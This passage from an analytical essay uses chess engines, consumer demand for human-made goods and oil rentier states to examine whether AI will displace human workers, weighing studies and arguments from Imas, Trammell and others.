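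Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine, arguing that if even they are thriving, people in other jobs can be more confident that AI will not displace them. That is reasonable for AI like the tools of the past ten years, most of which looked for one condition at a time and needed a doctor to choose and check them. It may not hold for AI that can do the whole job, since horses also did well while machines could do only part of their work.

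The rules that require a doctor could remain after the technical reasons for them are gone, but they protect radiologists only as long as governments and insurers keep them. Vara's certificate does not require any country to change its screening programme. But until September no such product existed for breast screening, so national guidelines had nothing to regulate. Each country now has to decide whether a doctor must look at every mammogram.

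## Chess: human play after machines became stronger

In chess, people working with computers once beat computers alone, but that advantage has disappeared. In February 1996 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, won a match against IBM's computer Deep Blue. He lost the rematch in May 1997 by 2½ points to 3½. Deep Blue was a specialised machine, but in 2006 a program on an ordinary desktop computer beat Vladimir Kramnik, who was then world champion. That was the last major match between a person and a machine, and today a program on a phone can beat the strongest players.

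### When teams beat both people and machines

In 1998 Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player may consult an engine, a program that analyses positions and suggests moves. A series of online "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 let people and computers team up in any combination. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first against a field that included grandmasters (players with the highest title) who also used computers. Shoresh (2024) reports in *Modeling the Centaur* that such teams, called centaurs, did better in these events than the best people or the best machines alone. The machines were nearly as strong, since an entry based on the chess supercomputer Hydra won the second tournament.

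In teams of people and chess programs, the people usually helped by deciding which program to trust when two disagreed, rather than by finding better moves themselves, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024).

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) followed 112 players through tournaments with and without engines up to 2017. In ordinary games, a player rated 183 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. When players could consult engines, their own rating had almost no effect on the result. Some people were consistently better than others at working with engines, but this skill was unrelated to their ability at ordinary chess, or even negatively related to it. Most of the players were far below grandmaster level, so the study provides little evidence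 about what a grandmaster could have added.

### How firmly we know that people stopped helping

Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, distinguish augmentation from synergy. Augmentation is the result a person and an AI achieve together minus what the person would achieve alone. Synergy is their joint result minus what the better of the two would achieve alone. Suppose that against the same opponents a person scores 20 points out of 100, an engine 70 and the two together 68. Augmentation is then 48 points, a large gain for the person, but synergy is minus 2 because the engine would score slightly higher alone. They cite a meta-analysis of experiments with people and AI that found augmentation on average, but no synergy.

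Chess engines are now so much stronger than people that a person can rarely improve on an engine's moves. *AI in Chess* (2026) puts the rating of Stockfish, a leading engine, above 3,700, about 820 points ahead of the best human. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated D points lower can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game, which for a gap of 820 is less than one point in a hundred games. Engines get their ratings mostly by playing each other, so engine and human ratings may not match exactly, but even with a gap of 400, the person could expect only about nine points in a hundred games.

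A much weaker human partner can still help a chess engine, as the amateurs showed in 2005, but helping gets harder as the engine improves. Suppose an engine finds the best move in 98 of 100 positions. A person who overrules it in five of those positions can correct at most two mistakes, and will replace the best move with a worse one at least three times.

Tournament results are consistent with this. In a 2017 freestyle event, an engine playing alone came first and the best centaur came third. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days for each move, the world championship that began in 2022 had produced 126 draws and no decisive games at the time of one count. Krakowski and colleagues found that 39% of ordinary games were drawn, compared with 54% of centaur games and 77% of games between engines.

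A clean test would enter the same engine many times, alone and with a person, on identical hardware, and none of this evidence comes from such a test. The draws are particularly hard to interpret. If perfect play leads to a draw, two nearly perfect teams will draw whether or not their human members contribute anything. Individual moves are also hard to judge, because an engine has to evaluate them. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* warns that an engine may favour teams that used an earlier version of the same program.

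Some evidence suggests that people could still help engines. Shoresh paired an engine with a program that imitates human players and found a lot of potential for synergy. But a person would have to recognise when the human move is better, and Marginal Revolution reports that a program now chooses between engines too. People therefore very likely no longer help engines in games of normal length, though this is less certain for correspondence games.

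The date of the change is also uncertain. *Chess AI Implications Other Fields* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying in February 2026 that the centaur era in chess lasted 15 or 20 years and that the one in software may be very brief. Centaurs won their clear victories over machines between 2005 and 2008, so the chess era may have been much shorter than he thinks.

### More players, more money and worse moves

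Human chess has done well since machines became stronger. Chess.com, the largest online platform, had 35 million accounts in June 2020 and now has more than 277 million, according to *Chess is booming* (Averre, 2026). Its users played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026, or about 30 million a day. Many accounts are surely dormant or duplicates, and nobody knows even roughly how many people play chess, according to a historian cited in *How Many Chess Players Are There In The World?* The usual figure of 600 million comes from a survey that the International Chess Federation (FIDE) extrapolated to the world in 2012.

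Averre attributes the boom to the pandemic, smartphones and the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit*. The boom began more than 20 years after Deep Blue's victory, so it shows that people will play and watch a game that machines play better, but not that machines made the game popular.

Prize money has grown too. Firstpost's *Magnus Carlsen tops chess earnings in 2025* (2026) counts 26 players who won more than $100,000 that year, many more than before. Anish Giri won $207,252. The Chess Drum's *Can you make a living playing chess?* (2019) puts his 2018 winnings at about $28,000, when he was about to become the world's fourth-ranked player. Players disputed the 2018 figures, which also leave out appearance fees.

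Engines have made it easier to become a strong player. A study of the gradual spread of chess computers found that they helped players improve by replacing scarce human training partners, according to a summary in the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Innovation and Entrepreneurship Research*. But people who trained with computers did not learn to exploit typical human mistakes. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a more recent study in which researchers took ideas from the program AlphaZero that were missing from human games and taught them to four top grandmasters, who then performed better.

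With engines, players can prepare so thoroughly that neither side makes a decisive mistake. Every slow game in the 2018 title match was a draw. Carlsen, who won the match on tie-breaks, later gave up the title and turned mainly to faster games, in which players make more errors, as TechSpot reports. He also promotes a form of chess with random starting positions, which makes memorised engine analysis almost useless. (The name "freestyle chess" now refers to this form too.) Both changes make for a better contest, even though players make worse moves.

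Cheating became much easier, because anyone who can secretly consult a phone can beat a champion. Organisers search players for devices, and online platforms compare players' moves with those of engines. Chess differs from most jobs, where better tools give customers a better product, because a player who uses an engine makes better moves but ruins the contest for spectators.

### Why a stronger machine is no substitute

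In November 2018, the chess world watched Carlsen's title match in London even though stronger engines were playing each other continuously online, as Wilkenfeld describes in *The New Atlantis*. The prizes also reflect this preference for human play. The 2017 tournament in which centaurs and engines competed offered $20,000 in total. Salesforce, which sells AI agents, is sponsoring the 2026 world championship match between Gukesh Dommaraju and Javokhir Sindarov, now under way in Geneva. That match has a prize fund of $2.5 million, according to Kommersant's *Матч за титул чемпиона мира в Сингапуре* (2026), a Russian news report.

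Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion who is now FIDE's deputy president, told Averre that even casual fans want to know who the best player is. Stronger engines don't settle that question. Spectators also enjoy watching people under pressure. In the sixth game in Geneva, Sindarov gave up material for an attack, Gukesh ran short of time and blundered on move 23, and the game ended two moves later (Lichess, *WCC 2026 Round 6*, 2026). Engines can also make such games more enjoyable. FIDE's new president, Timur Turlov, wants broadcasts to use AI to show amateurs the threats on the board.

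Rank in chess is a pure status good. There is one world champion and a fixed number of top places, however many people play. If engines helped everyone improve equally, the standard of play would rise but nobody's rank would change. Players therefore always have a reason to train more, which benefits people who sell training.

Organisers can create more titles, and some pay well. The women's champion, Ju Wenjun, won $300,000 in a single event in 2025, more than Carlsen's biggest prize that year. But a new title is worth money only if people care who holds it, and their attention is limited.

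### Superstar pay

Prize income is very unequal even among the best players. The top 20 earned about $8.5 million in 2025, and 43% of this went to four of them.

| Player | Rank by prize money, 2025 | Prize money |
|---|---|---|
| Magnus Carlsen | 1 | $1,455,276 |
| Fabiano Caruana | 2 | $889,598 |
| Javokhir Sindarov | 10 | $349,955 |
| Anna Muzychuk | 20 | $166,143 |

Income drops quickly below the top earners. Teimour Radjabov, who has won more than $1.1 million in his career, won $6,275 in 2025, according to Idman.Biz's *Chess.com ranks top prize money earners in chess history* (2026). Income also varies from year to year. Gukesh won over $1.5 million in 2024, when he became champion (The Bridge's *Gukesh, Humpy among four Indians in 2024 highest chess earners list* (2025)), and $202,292 in 2025.

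The economist Sherwin Rosen explained this pattern in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). It arises when audiences don't accept several mediocre performances in place of one excellent one, and a performer can reach a larger audience at little extra cost.

Suppose 100 towns each have 1,000 chess fans, who will pay $10 to watch the best match in the country and $9 to watch any other. Without broadcasting, each town needs its own match. The best match earns $10,000 and each of the others earns $9,000. Then broadcasting lets everybody watch any match, at no cost to the organisers. Those running the other matches cut their prices towards zero to keep their audiences, so the best match can charge only the extra $1 that fans will pay to watch it. All 100,000 fans pay that dollar, so the best match now earns $100,000.

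| | Local halls | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Income of the best match | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Income of each other match | $9,000 | almost nothing |
| Total spending by fans | $901,000 | about $100,000 |

A small difference in quality now decides who earns any income. The fans are better off, because they see the best match for a tenth of the price, but 99 pairs of players have lost their living. Real audiences vary more, and many people prefer a player from their own country or a commentator who speaks their language. Streaming income, which prize lists leave out, is probably concentrated in the same way, since a popular player can entertain a million viewers as easily as a thousand.

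### How many people can live from chess

There were more than 2,000 grandmasters in 2022, according to *How To Become A Grandmaster In Chess*. The number of people who won over $100,000 in 2025 was 26, or about 1% of that total. FIDE's 2025 World Cup, one of the biggest tournaments of the year, had a purse of $2 million for 206 players (FIDE's *India makes its move* (2025)), so an equal split would have given each less than $10,000. Many players lose money at smaller events. At a 2017 championship, more than 75 grandmasters competed for a first prize of €4,000, and taking part cost about €500 (Dot Esports).

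Grandmaster Maurice Ashley says that players outside the top 20 have to combine teaching, writing, lectures and commentary to get by, and that teaching is the most reliable of these. Rosen's theory explains that teaching is reliable because a coach can give only so many lessons a week, so the best coach cannot take everyone else's pupils.

Nobody has a good count of the people who earn a living from chess. If every grandmaster did, and another 50 people per grandmaster worked full-time as coaches, organisers or commentators, chess would provide about 100,000 jobs worldwide, 6% of the number in the Philippine call-centre industry. Chess is good evidence that an activity can keep its meaning and its audience after machines surpass people at it, but it gives little reason to think that such activities could employ most of the people whom machines replace.

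### Are games too different from work?

One objection is that chess shows nothing about work, because in a game the human effort is the product. For example, people still watch runners race, even though they rarely hire runners to carry messages.

Chess itself supports this objection. People who want to know the best move in a position, for example to prepare an opening or check an old game, use an engine because it gives better answers. Human players kept their audience only where people were paying to see a contest. Chess cannot show how many other goods are worth more because a person made them.

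The objection also applies to the jobs that support most chess professionals, such as teaching. Pupils mainly want to play better, and might accept lessons from a machine. ChessBase advertises its program Fritz 21 as "your personal chess coach" beside *Chess by the Numbers* (2026), its press release about the title match. If such programs become good teachers, many grandmasters will lose their main source of income, even though the champions will keep their audience.

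## Coffee shops and art prints: do buyers pay for a human?

Spectators pay to watch people play chess, but anyone who only wants the best move uses an engine. Most purchases fall between those two cases, including the cup of coffee that Imas uses as the opening example in *What will be scarce?*. Starbucks sells one of the most standardised products in the economy, and the technology to make it with fewer staff has existed for years. The company used that technology to improve its thin margins, then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop and rolling back automation. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had led more customers to stay.

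On its own, this is weak evidence. Starbucks changed its staffing, cups and seats together, so customers who stay longer may be doing so for the seats rather than the baristas. The extra staff may also have helped only because the machines weren't good enough yet, in which case Starbucks would reverse the decision once the machines improved. Imas's argument depends on customers who would still want a barista, and pay extra for one, even if a machine served the same coffee just as quickly.

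### How cheap goods could create demand for people

Imas bases his argument on the history of farming. In 1900 about 40% of American workers were farmers, and today fewer than 2% are. Machines made food cheaper, and although Americans eat more than they did then, people can eat only so much, so food took a shrinking share of their income. Workers moved to factories and later to services, the kind of shift economists call structural change.

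Imas expects AI to make most goods cheaper, as tractors did with food. The same income would then buy more, making people richer in real terms. As people get richer, they spend a growing share of their income on goods with a high income elasticity. He argues that many of these are human-provided goods, which buyers value more because a person makes or delivers them. Spending on these goods pays the people who provide them, so jobs would shift to what he calls the relational sector.

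Small differences in income elasticity make a large difference to the share of income spent on human-provided goods. If a household spends 20% of its income on these goods and its income grows tenfold, an elasticity of 1.2 means its spending on them grows almost 16-fold and takes up 32% of its budget. With an elasticity of 0.8, the share drops to about 13%.

Services could also take a larger share of spending simply because they become relatively expensive. If machines make goods cheaper and a haircut still takes half an hour, the price of a haircut rises relative to goods, and people who still want haircuts spend more of their money on them. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. But in a 2021 paper that Imas relies on, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri estimate that rising incomes explain more than 75% of structural change and relative prices about a quarter. This supports Imas's argument,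 because rising incomes would move spending towards human service even if machines improved as fast in services as in goods.

However, the estimate concerns shifts between farming, manufacturing and services, and services include data entry as well as nursing. Imas's evidence on rich households has a similar weakness. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap was larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Joachim Hubmer, in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, likewise found that richer households spend relatively more on goods that take a lot of labour to produce. But a good may take a lot of labour only because nobody has automated it. Most of a tax adviser's bill, for example, pays for human work, though few clients care whether a human does the sums.

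Imas told Patel that ballerinas and other performers are the wrong jobs to have in mind. A doctor, for example, fills in insurance forms, phones drug companies and talks to patients. If AI did everything except deliver the diagnosis and support the patient, and patients would pay more to have a person do that, Imas would count the doctor's job as relational. On this broad view, the relational sector is already large. Imas reports that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans, close to a third of all jobs.

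But as with radiologists, automating the rest of the job would let each doctor see more patients, so fewer doctors would be needed unless patients wanted much more time with a doctor.

Imas claims only that labour will remain a substantial part of the economy, which is less than some of his readers assume. He accepts that labour's share of income may fall and that the owners of land, energy and compute may receive a great deal of income. He also doesn't promise workers more independence, since a tailor who stitches suits by hand may still work for someone else's company.

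### Wanting what others cannot have

Imas thinks people are unlikely ever to have enough human service, the way they can have enough food, because part of what they want is to have something that others want and can't get. He takes the idea from the French thinker René Girard, who held that people learn what to desire from one another.

Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested whether people will pay more for something when others are barred from buying it. They ran the experiment with 118 people at a university, in groups of four, six or eight. Each participant wrote down the most they would pay for a T-shirt made specially for experiments. The experimenter then drew a price at random, and anyone who had offered more than that bought a shirt at the drawn price, so nobody gained by understating what the shirt was worth to them. In some groups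 the experimenter first rolled a die to bar between one and three people from buying. The median offer was $2.50 in the ordinary groups and $5 in the groups with exclusion, and the average offer was nearly 50% higher with exclusion. The remaining buyers weren't competing for a limited number of shirts.

In auctions for a single shirt, excluding people raised bids, even though having fewer bidders should lower the price. When the experimenter barred two of six people at random, the other four bid almost 60% more on average than six people did when everyone could take part.

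Imas and Madarász explain these results with a simple formula:

value to the buyer = v + α × (w − v)

v is what the thing would be worth to the buyer if other people's desire for it didn't matter, w is what it would be worth to the person who wants it most but can't have it, and α measures how much the buyer enjoys the difference between w and v. The second term applies only if w is larger than v. Suppose v is $4 for a print and α is 0.5. If w is $7, the print is worth $5.50 to the buyer. If w is $3, the print is still worth $4.

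An online experiment with 446 buyers supported the formula. Some buyers knew that the others in their group wanted an art print at least as much as they did. These buyers offered $3.67 when one of the others might lose the chance to buy it, and 68 cents more when three might. When the others wanted the print less, exclusion had no significant effect on offers. The taste for exclusion is common but not universal, since about half of the first set of buyers raised their offers when more people might miss out, and a fifth lowered them.

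In the last experiment, 100 people said what they would pay for a print if everyone could buy it, and what they would pay if only 60 of them could. The median price rose from $4 to $6, a 50% increase, though Imas calls it a near-doubling in his essay.

Imas uses this taste to answer the fear that automation will shrink the economy for lack of customers, with displaced workers unable to buy anything and the machines' owners already having all they want. Demand for status goods need not level off, so if owners keep competing for exclusive things, they will keep spending.

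But they needn't spend the money on things made by people. None of these experiments compared a human maker with a machine, and a company can limit the supply of factory goods too. Imas and Madarász mention limited-edition trainers that sell at markups of 800% to 1,000% over similar pairs, and a Chinese phone maker that picked its customers at random from a long list. The owner of an automated factory could sell exclusivity the same way without hiring anyone. A taste for exclusivity also can't explain why a whole population would keep buying handmade suits, because owning one would no longer set anyone apart if every family had one.

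### Does a human maker raise the price?

Imas bases the link between exclusivity and human work on experiments he ran with Graelin Mandel. People bid for physical art prints after reading descriptions that varied how much AI had contributed. In his essay, Imas reports that being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-made one. If both kinds sold for $20 in a large edition, the single human-made print would sell for $28.80 and the single AI-made one for $24.20.

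He described a starker result to Patel, in which the price of the human-made print fell a lot when there were 500 copies, but the number of copies made no difference for AI-made prints. He may have been describing different conditions or simplifying in conversation. Both accounts support the idea that rarity is worth more when a person made the object. But according to the essay's more precise figures, a seller of AI art can still charge about a fifth more for a unique copy.

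Imas told Patel that a unique print gives the buyer a connection with the artist, which is weaker when there are 500 copies. Wanting that connection differs from enjoying the exclusion of others, and it fits Imas's broader case better, since parents want a good teacher for their child whether or not other children have one.

Other research finds that people prefer human work when asked for their opinion. East Carolina University's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) describes one such result. Columbia Business School reports five studies in which art labelled as AI-made inspired less awe and empathy. Another Columbia project used 28 images, half of them lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half AI imitations. People generally couldn't tell the two apart, and they valued work labelled as human more highly only when they saw it beside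 work labelled as AI-made. Human artists may therefore gain from making the contrast obvious.

However, people who rate AI work lower aren't always willing to pay less for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson asked 654 people to judge a short story labelled as either human-written or AI-generated. Readers rated the story lower when they thought AI had written it, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to give up as much money and effort to finish it.

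*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is the most direct test of whether buyers will pay for a human. It used a small market for computer games with 1,025 participants and real payments. Amateurs and professionals from creative industries improved simple games by instructing an AI coding agent over three rounds, and they could try the game after each round. The competing games were made by another AI, which sent the same agent a single instruction and never tested the result. In the first study, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents to play an AI-designed game for at least a minute instead of the basic version, and 37 cents for a human-designed one. The professionals' games also sold for less than the AI's.

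Telling buyers whether a human or an AI had designed a game made no measurable difference to how they valued it. Buyers who weren't told valued the AI's games 6.8 cents more than the human-designed ones, and buyers who were told valued them 6.0 cents more. Telling buyers that the human designer would receive their money didn't help the human-designed games either. Buyers who weren't told who had designed the games couldn't identify the human work. They gave AI-designed games a 59% chance of being made by a human and human-designed games a 58% chance.

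These results count against the hope that a "made by humans" label will protect ordinary creative jobs. They count less against Imas's broader argument, because AI wrote the code for every game, so buyers were never offered one made entirely by humans. If AI involvement alone makes a product feel less rare, as Imas and Mandel found, a human designer could do little to make these games feel rarer.

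The buyers also knew nothing about the designers. In *Someday we will all be artists*, Imas describes discovering a band called Geese and immediately reading everything he could find about its members, which changed what the songs meant to him. Buyers who spent a minute with a stranger's game had no such connection. Conlon and Schwardmann think their findings apply to the kind of creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about markets with stars, such as music and books. If those markets do differ, the premium for human work may go mainly to people the buyer knows or has heard of, and as in chess, few people can be famous.

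The experiment also measured how the designers felt about their work, which sales figures would miss. About 81% were at least moderately proud of their games, and almost half loved making them. Most had expected to beat the AI. After watching it design a game, people made somewhat better games but took slightly less pride in them.

### Why singers did not take over the economy

Trammell agrees that at any given time the rich spend more than the poor on human service, but he denies that this predicts what people will buy when everyone is rich. In a comment below Imas's essay, he points out that this difference has probably existed since the Dark Ages, and that people are now hundreds of times richer yet spend almost none of their income on human performers. Economic growth gave people more money, but also new machine-made things to spend it on. The spending of a medieval Englishman with forty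 times the average income is therefore a poor guide to that of an American on $40,000 a year today, and the spending of today's billionaires may be an equally poor guide to an automated future.

Trammell gave Patel the example of a Mongolian centuries ago trying to predict the effects of automation. Knowing only the goods of his time, he might have expected people to get all the yogurt, yurts and horse transport they wanted, and then spend the rest of their money on singers.

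The dispute is about whether machine-made goods get cheaper faster than people find new ones to want. Suppose a household has an income of 100 and spends 80 on a basket of machine-made goods and 20 on human services. If automation cuts the price of the basket by 90%, to 8, and the household wants nothing else that machines make, it has 92 left for human services. But people may meanwhile invent more baskets of machine-made goods, also costing 8 each, and the household may want those too.

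| Baskets the household wants | Spent on machine-made goods | Left for human services |
|---|---|---|
| 1, before automation | 80 | 20 |
| 1, after automation | 8 | 92 |
| 5, after automation | 40 | 60 |
| 10, after automation | 80 | 20 |
| 12, after automation | 96 | 4 |

The second row is an extreme version of Imas's forecast, and the last is closer to Trammell's. Their effect on workers depends on prices as well as shares of spending. Suppose that before automation workers received 60 out of every 100 spent, with 20 coming from human services and 40 from making goods. Their 60 bought three-quarters of a basket of goods. If people want ten baskets after automation, workers earn only 20, but this now buys two and a half baskets. If people want twelve, workers earn 4, which buys half a basket, a third less than before automation. To buy as many goods as they used to, workers need human services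 to keep 6% of spending.

Imas replies that the decline of craftsmen during industrialisation doesn't settle whether buyers will pay for human work. Most households then were still poor enough to choose a cheap factory shirt over a handmade one, and buyers might choose differently once basic goods cost almost nothing. He adds that photography took customers from many portrait painters after 1839, but painters turned to things a camera couldn't do, and he believes more people now make a living as artists, broadly defined, than ever before. One of his readers objected that the camera automated only the making of likenesses, whereas AI also takes over drafting, style and technical skill, which leaves artists fewer ways to stand out.

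Performers may be an unfair test, because recordings and broadcasts let one singer or chess player reach millions of people. Spending on singers can therefore stay tiny while people hear more singing than ever. Care and teaching employ far more people, partly because each worker can look after or teach only a limited number of people at a time. But these sectors grew while machines couldn't do the work, so we can't tell from their size how many customers would choose a person over a capable machine.

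Hubmer's data partly support both sides. Growth by itself raised the demand for labour, because richer households favour labour-intensive goods. Technology lowered it and, by Trammell's reading, lowered it by more than growth raised it, so labour's share of income fell. Imas conceded to Patel that labour's share could go to zero if new machine-made goods appear fast enough and new human-provided ones don't. He does expect some new kinds of human service, such as designing experiences and certifying where things came from.

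The price of computing has dropped faster than people have found valuable new uses for it, though this may have changed recently. Patel said the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, but the economist Chad Jones found that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. Patel added that an H100 chip now costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though better chips are available, because smarter models have made computing more useful. If AI keeps creating uses for machines at this rate, Trammell's forecast becomes more likely.

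### Money that leaves the human economy

Even people who work in human services spend much of their pay on machine-made goods. Patel argued to his guests that this money leaves the human economy and little of it returns. A robot factory buys parts and energy from other automated firms and doesn't need a human barista. The human economy could therefore become an ever smaller share of the total economy.

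Workers' share of income depends mostly on how much the owners of the machines spend on human services. If everyone spends 20% of their income on these services, workers receive 20% of all income. If workers still spend 20% but owners spend only 5%, owners pay workers $5 for every $100 they receive. Workers also spend a fifth of their income on each other's services, which raises their total to $6.25, or about 6% of all income. Workers' own spending makes little difference because owners have nearly all the money.

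Some owners may spend very little. Patel observed that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial-arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares, where it can grow. Once robots could build the new factories, such savings would no longer pay wages, and only consumption would require human workers.

Over time, the people who save most would also own most. Suppose two owners start with 100 each. One spends freely on services provided by people, so her wealth grows by 2% a year, while the other reinvests nearly everything and his grows by 10%. After 50 years she has about 270 and he has more than 11,700, so she owns about 2% of their combined wealth. Trammell concluded that in the long run the capital share of the whole economy would equal the capital share of the saver's spending, which is 100% if he buys only machines.

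Imas answered that few people want wealth for its own sake. Most want admiration, so they eventually buy things or, like the industrialists of the past, build libraries. If people ran out of uses for machines, the returns on saving would fall and the rich would consume more. Trammell replied that some people already never feel they have enough. They haven't taken over the economy because they die and their heirs or foundations spend the money. That could change if people lived longer.

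This is a serious objection to any forecast that labour will keep a substantial share of income, because a few such savers are enough to prevent that. It is a weaker reason to expect low wages. In the example, the owner who likes human service is almost three times as rich after 50 years as at the start, and can hire more people than before. The saver's fortune hurts her staff only if he outbids them for something they need, such as land.

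### When the machine is the better therapist

Customers' tastes may change too. Imas told Patel he often hears that people are not used to AI yet, and will come to see an AI therapist as the better product. He called the question complicated, but gave one reason to think that the preference for people will last. People who feel that social contact belongs with other humans are more likely to find a partner and have children, so evolution should favour them. Patel replied that this depends on how people reproduce in the future. Natural selection also takes many generations, so we can't infer much from it about what patients will want in 2050.

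A lasting preference may not be enough either, because it has to outweigh everything the machine does better. Suppose an AI therapy session costs $5, and a patient would pay $30 extra for an equally good human therapist. If the AI's treatment works better and the patient values the improvement at $20, the human can charge at most 5 + 30 − 20 = $15. If the improvement is worth $35, the human can't charge anything, even though the patient's preference for a person hasn't changed. A taste for human contact raises the cap that compute puts on pay in Restrepo's model, and an AI like the tireless therapist he imagines lowers it again.

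Such an improvement may be impossible for some services, because the customer wants a person's attention and not just a result. A widower may want to talk to someone who has also lost a wife. But for much of what people call service, customers mainly want a result. Kuttner, for example, only wanted an answer from his phone company, and the AI gave it to him sooner than the human agent.

The experiments with prints, stories and games can't show how large the human premium is for a nurse or a teacher, and jobs like theirs make up much more of Imas's relational sector than art does. Imas told Patel that economists need to ask customers what they would pay for a service if machines did every task, and what they would pay if a person did one of them. They would have to repeat this for many jobs, and nobody has collected such data. Until someone does, Imas's 50 million jobs are best treated as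 jobs that a preference for people might protect.

Trammell expects even the roles most firmly reserved for humans to be temporary. He told Patel that people now insist on human judges, jurors and legislators, but that they have changed how they organise politics many times, and AI-run systems would probably displace human-run ones if they worked much better.

### Countries without rich customers

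Human services depend on customers who have money left after buying everything else, so Imas says his argument works best for rich countries. One of his readers doubted that it works even there unless the gains from AI reach most of the population. Many developing countries have built their economies on making commodities for rich ones. If automation lets rich countries produce these goods at home, people in the exporting countries lose income they could have spent on one another's services.

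They couldn't replace it by serving each other more. Suppose a town earns 100 a year from a factory and spends all of it on imported food, fuel and machines. If the factory closes, the residents can still teach each other's children and cut each other's hair, but that work doesn't bring in the 100 they need for imports. Some could sell human service to foreigners, for instance as guides or hotel staff, if enough rich visitors want to come. Imas told Patel that economists, himself included, have given too little thought to what such countries should do.

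## Oil states: governments that do not need their people's work

Unlike a factory town, an oil state can pay for its imports without its people's work. An oil well needs few workers, and much of a barrel's price is rent, meaning income above the cost of production. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its revenue from such income and little from taxing its people's work. If machines did nearly all work, every government could end up in this position. Rentier states therefore offer some evidence about bargaining power, which economic models of automation mostly leave out.

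Some scholars expect the rulers of oil states to buy public support with generous welfare. Others expect them to neglect their people, because a healthier and better educated population adds little to an oil ruler's income and may be harder to control.

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) describes two countries, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, that each fit one of the predictions. Between 1995 and 2014, both received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Both were desperately poor when the autocrats who ruled them for decades took power, Sultan Qaboos in Oman in 1970 and Teodoro Obiang in Equatorial Guinea in 1979. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 and stayed above the sub-Saharan average of 89.

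Infant mortality counts deaths before age one and child mortality counts deaths before age five, so using the same measure for both countries would not narrow the 2010 gap. A more important difference is that Oman has exported oil since 1967, while Equatorial Guinea produced hardly any before the 1990s and so had much less time to spend the money. Even so, most Equatorial Guineans lived in abject poverty after more than a decade of oil wealth, which the president's small circle kept for itself.

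### Why Oman built schools

At first, oil did not lead Oman's government to spend much on its people. Qaboos's father, Sultan Said, thought that education bred rebellion, and told British diplomats that Britain had lost India by educating its people. In 1968 he budgeted 75% of spending for defence, 1.3% for health and 0.8% for education.

A rebellion had begun in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965. The rebels' main complaint was that Oman stayed poor while oil income grew and neighbouring countries prospered. In 1968 they became openly Marxist and set out to take over the whole country, and a year later another group began organising young people in the north. When that group attacked the army in 1970, Qaboos and his British backers deposed Said.

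Within days the new sultan, Qaboos, ordered schools, clinics and water supplies. Oman had 750 pupils in June 1970 and 10,000 by the end of the year. The number of schools rose from three to 68 by 1973. Oil paid for both the schools and the army. In 1975 defence and security still took 45% of the budget, which had grown more than sixfold in two years. By 1976 the army had defeated the rebels, after many of their supporters had gone over to the sultan.

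Eibl and Hertog conclude that oil rulers pay for welfare when an organised mass movement threatens to take over the central government. Without such a threat, they prefer to keep the money. They usually send the army against separatists, because welfare rarely satisfies people who want their own state. Rulers without oil may also want to buy support but often can't afford it, especially while paying for a war.

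They tested this on countries around the world since 1950, using experts' ratings of how seriously mass movements threatened each regime. They compared each threatened oil state with a combination of unthreatened countries that had developed in the same way until the threat arose. Over the next 15 years, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the threatened oil states than in the comparison, and access to health care and basic education became more equal. The results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist threats brought no consistent improvement, and neither did threats of any kind in countries without oil.

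The sample is small, and the result holds only for left-wing movements, not for the few religious or fascist ones. Revolts also don't happen at random, so something else about these countries may have led to both the revolt and the schools. That is less likely for Oman, because the archives record Qaboos and the British saying privately that development was necessary to prevent a revolution. But Eibl and Hertog did not test whether unthreatened oil rulers spend less on their people than rulers without oil, so their study can't show that oil itself causes neglect.

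### Does oil keep dictators in power?

Norway avoided both revolt and neglect. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden points out that when the country found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest bureaucracy, working courts and a critical press. Norway put its oil income into a state fund now worth over $300,000 per citizen. But oil provides only about 30% of the government's revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia, so Norway's government still depends mainly on people who work.

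In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) studied whether democracy protects other countries too. They compared each of 12 developing countries, after its oil discoveries peaked, with a weighted mix of similar countries that had no such peak. On average, democracy scores ended up 8% lower than in the comparison. India and Colombia, the only two strong democracies in the sample, showed no significant change.

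India and Colombia are only two cases, and neither was a rentier state. Just before their peaks, rent from all natural resources made up about 2% of India's economy and 7% of Colombia's, compared with 48% of Gabon's. These cases show that a democracy can survive finding oil, but neither tests whether a democracy can survive when it depends on oil income.

Researchers also disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Many earlier studies compared oil states with other countries, which can mislead if whatever made a country authoritarian also left it with little but oil to sell. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to prevent democracy.

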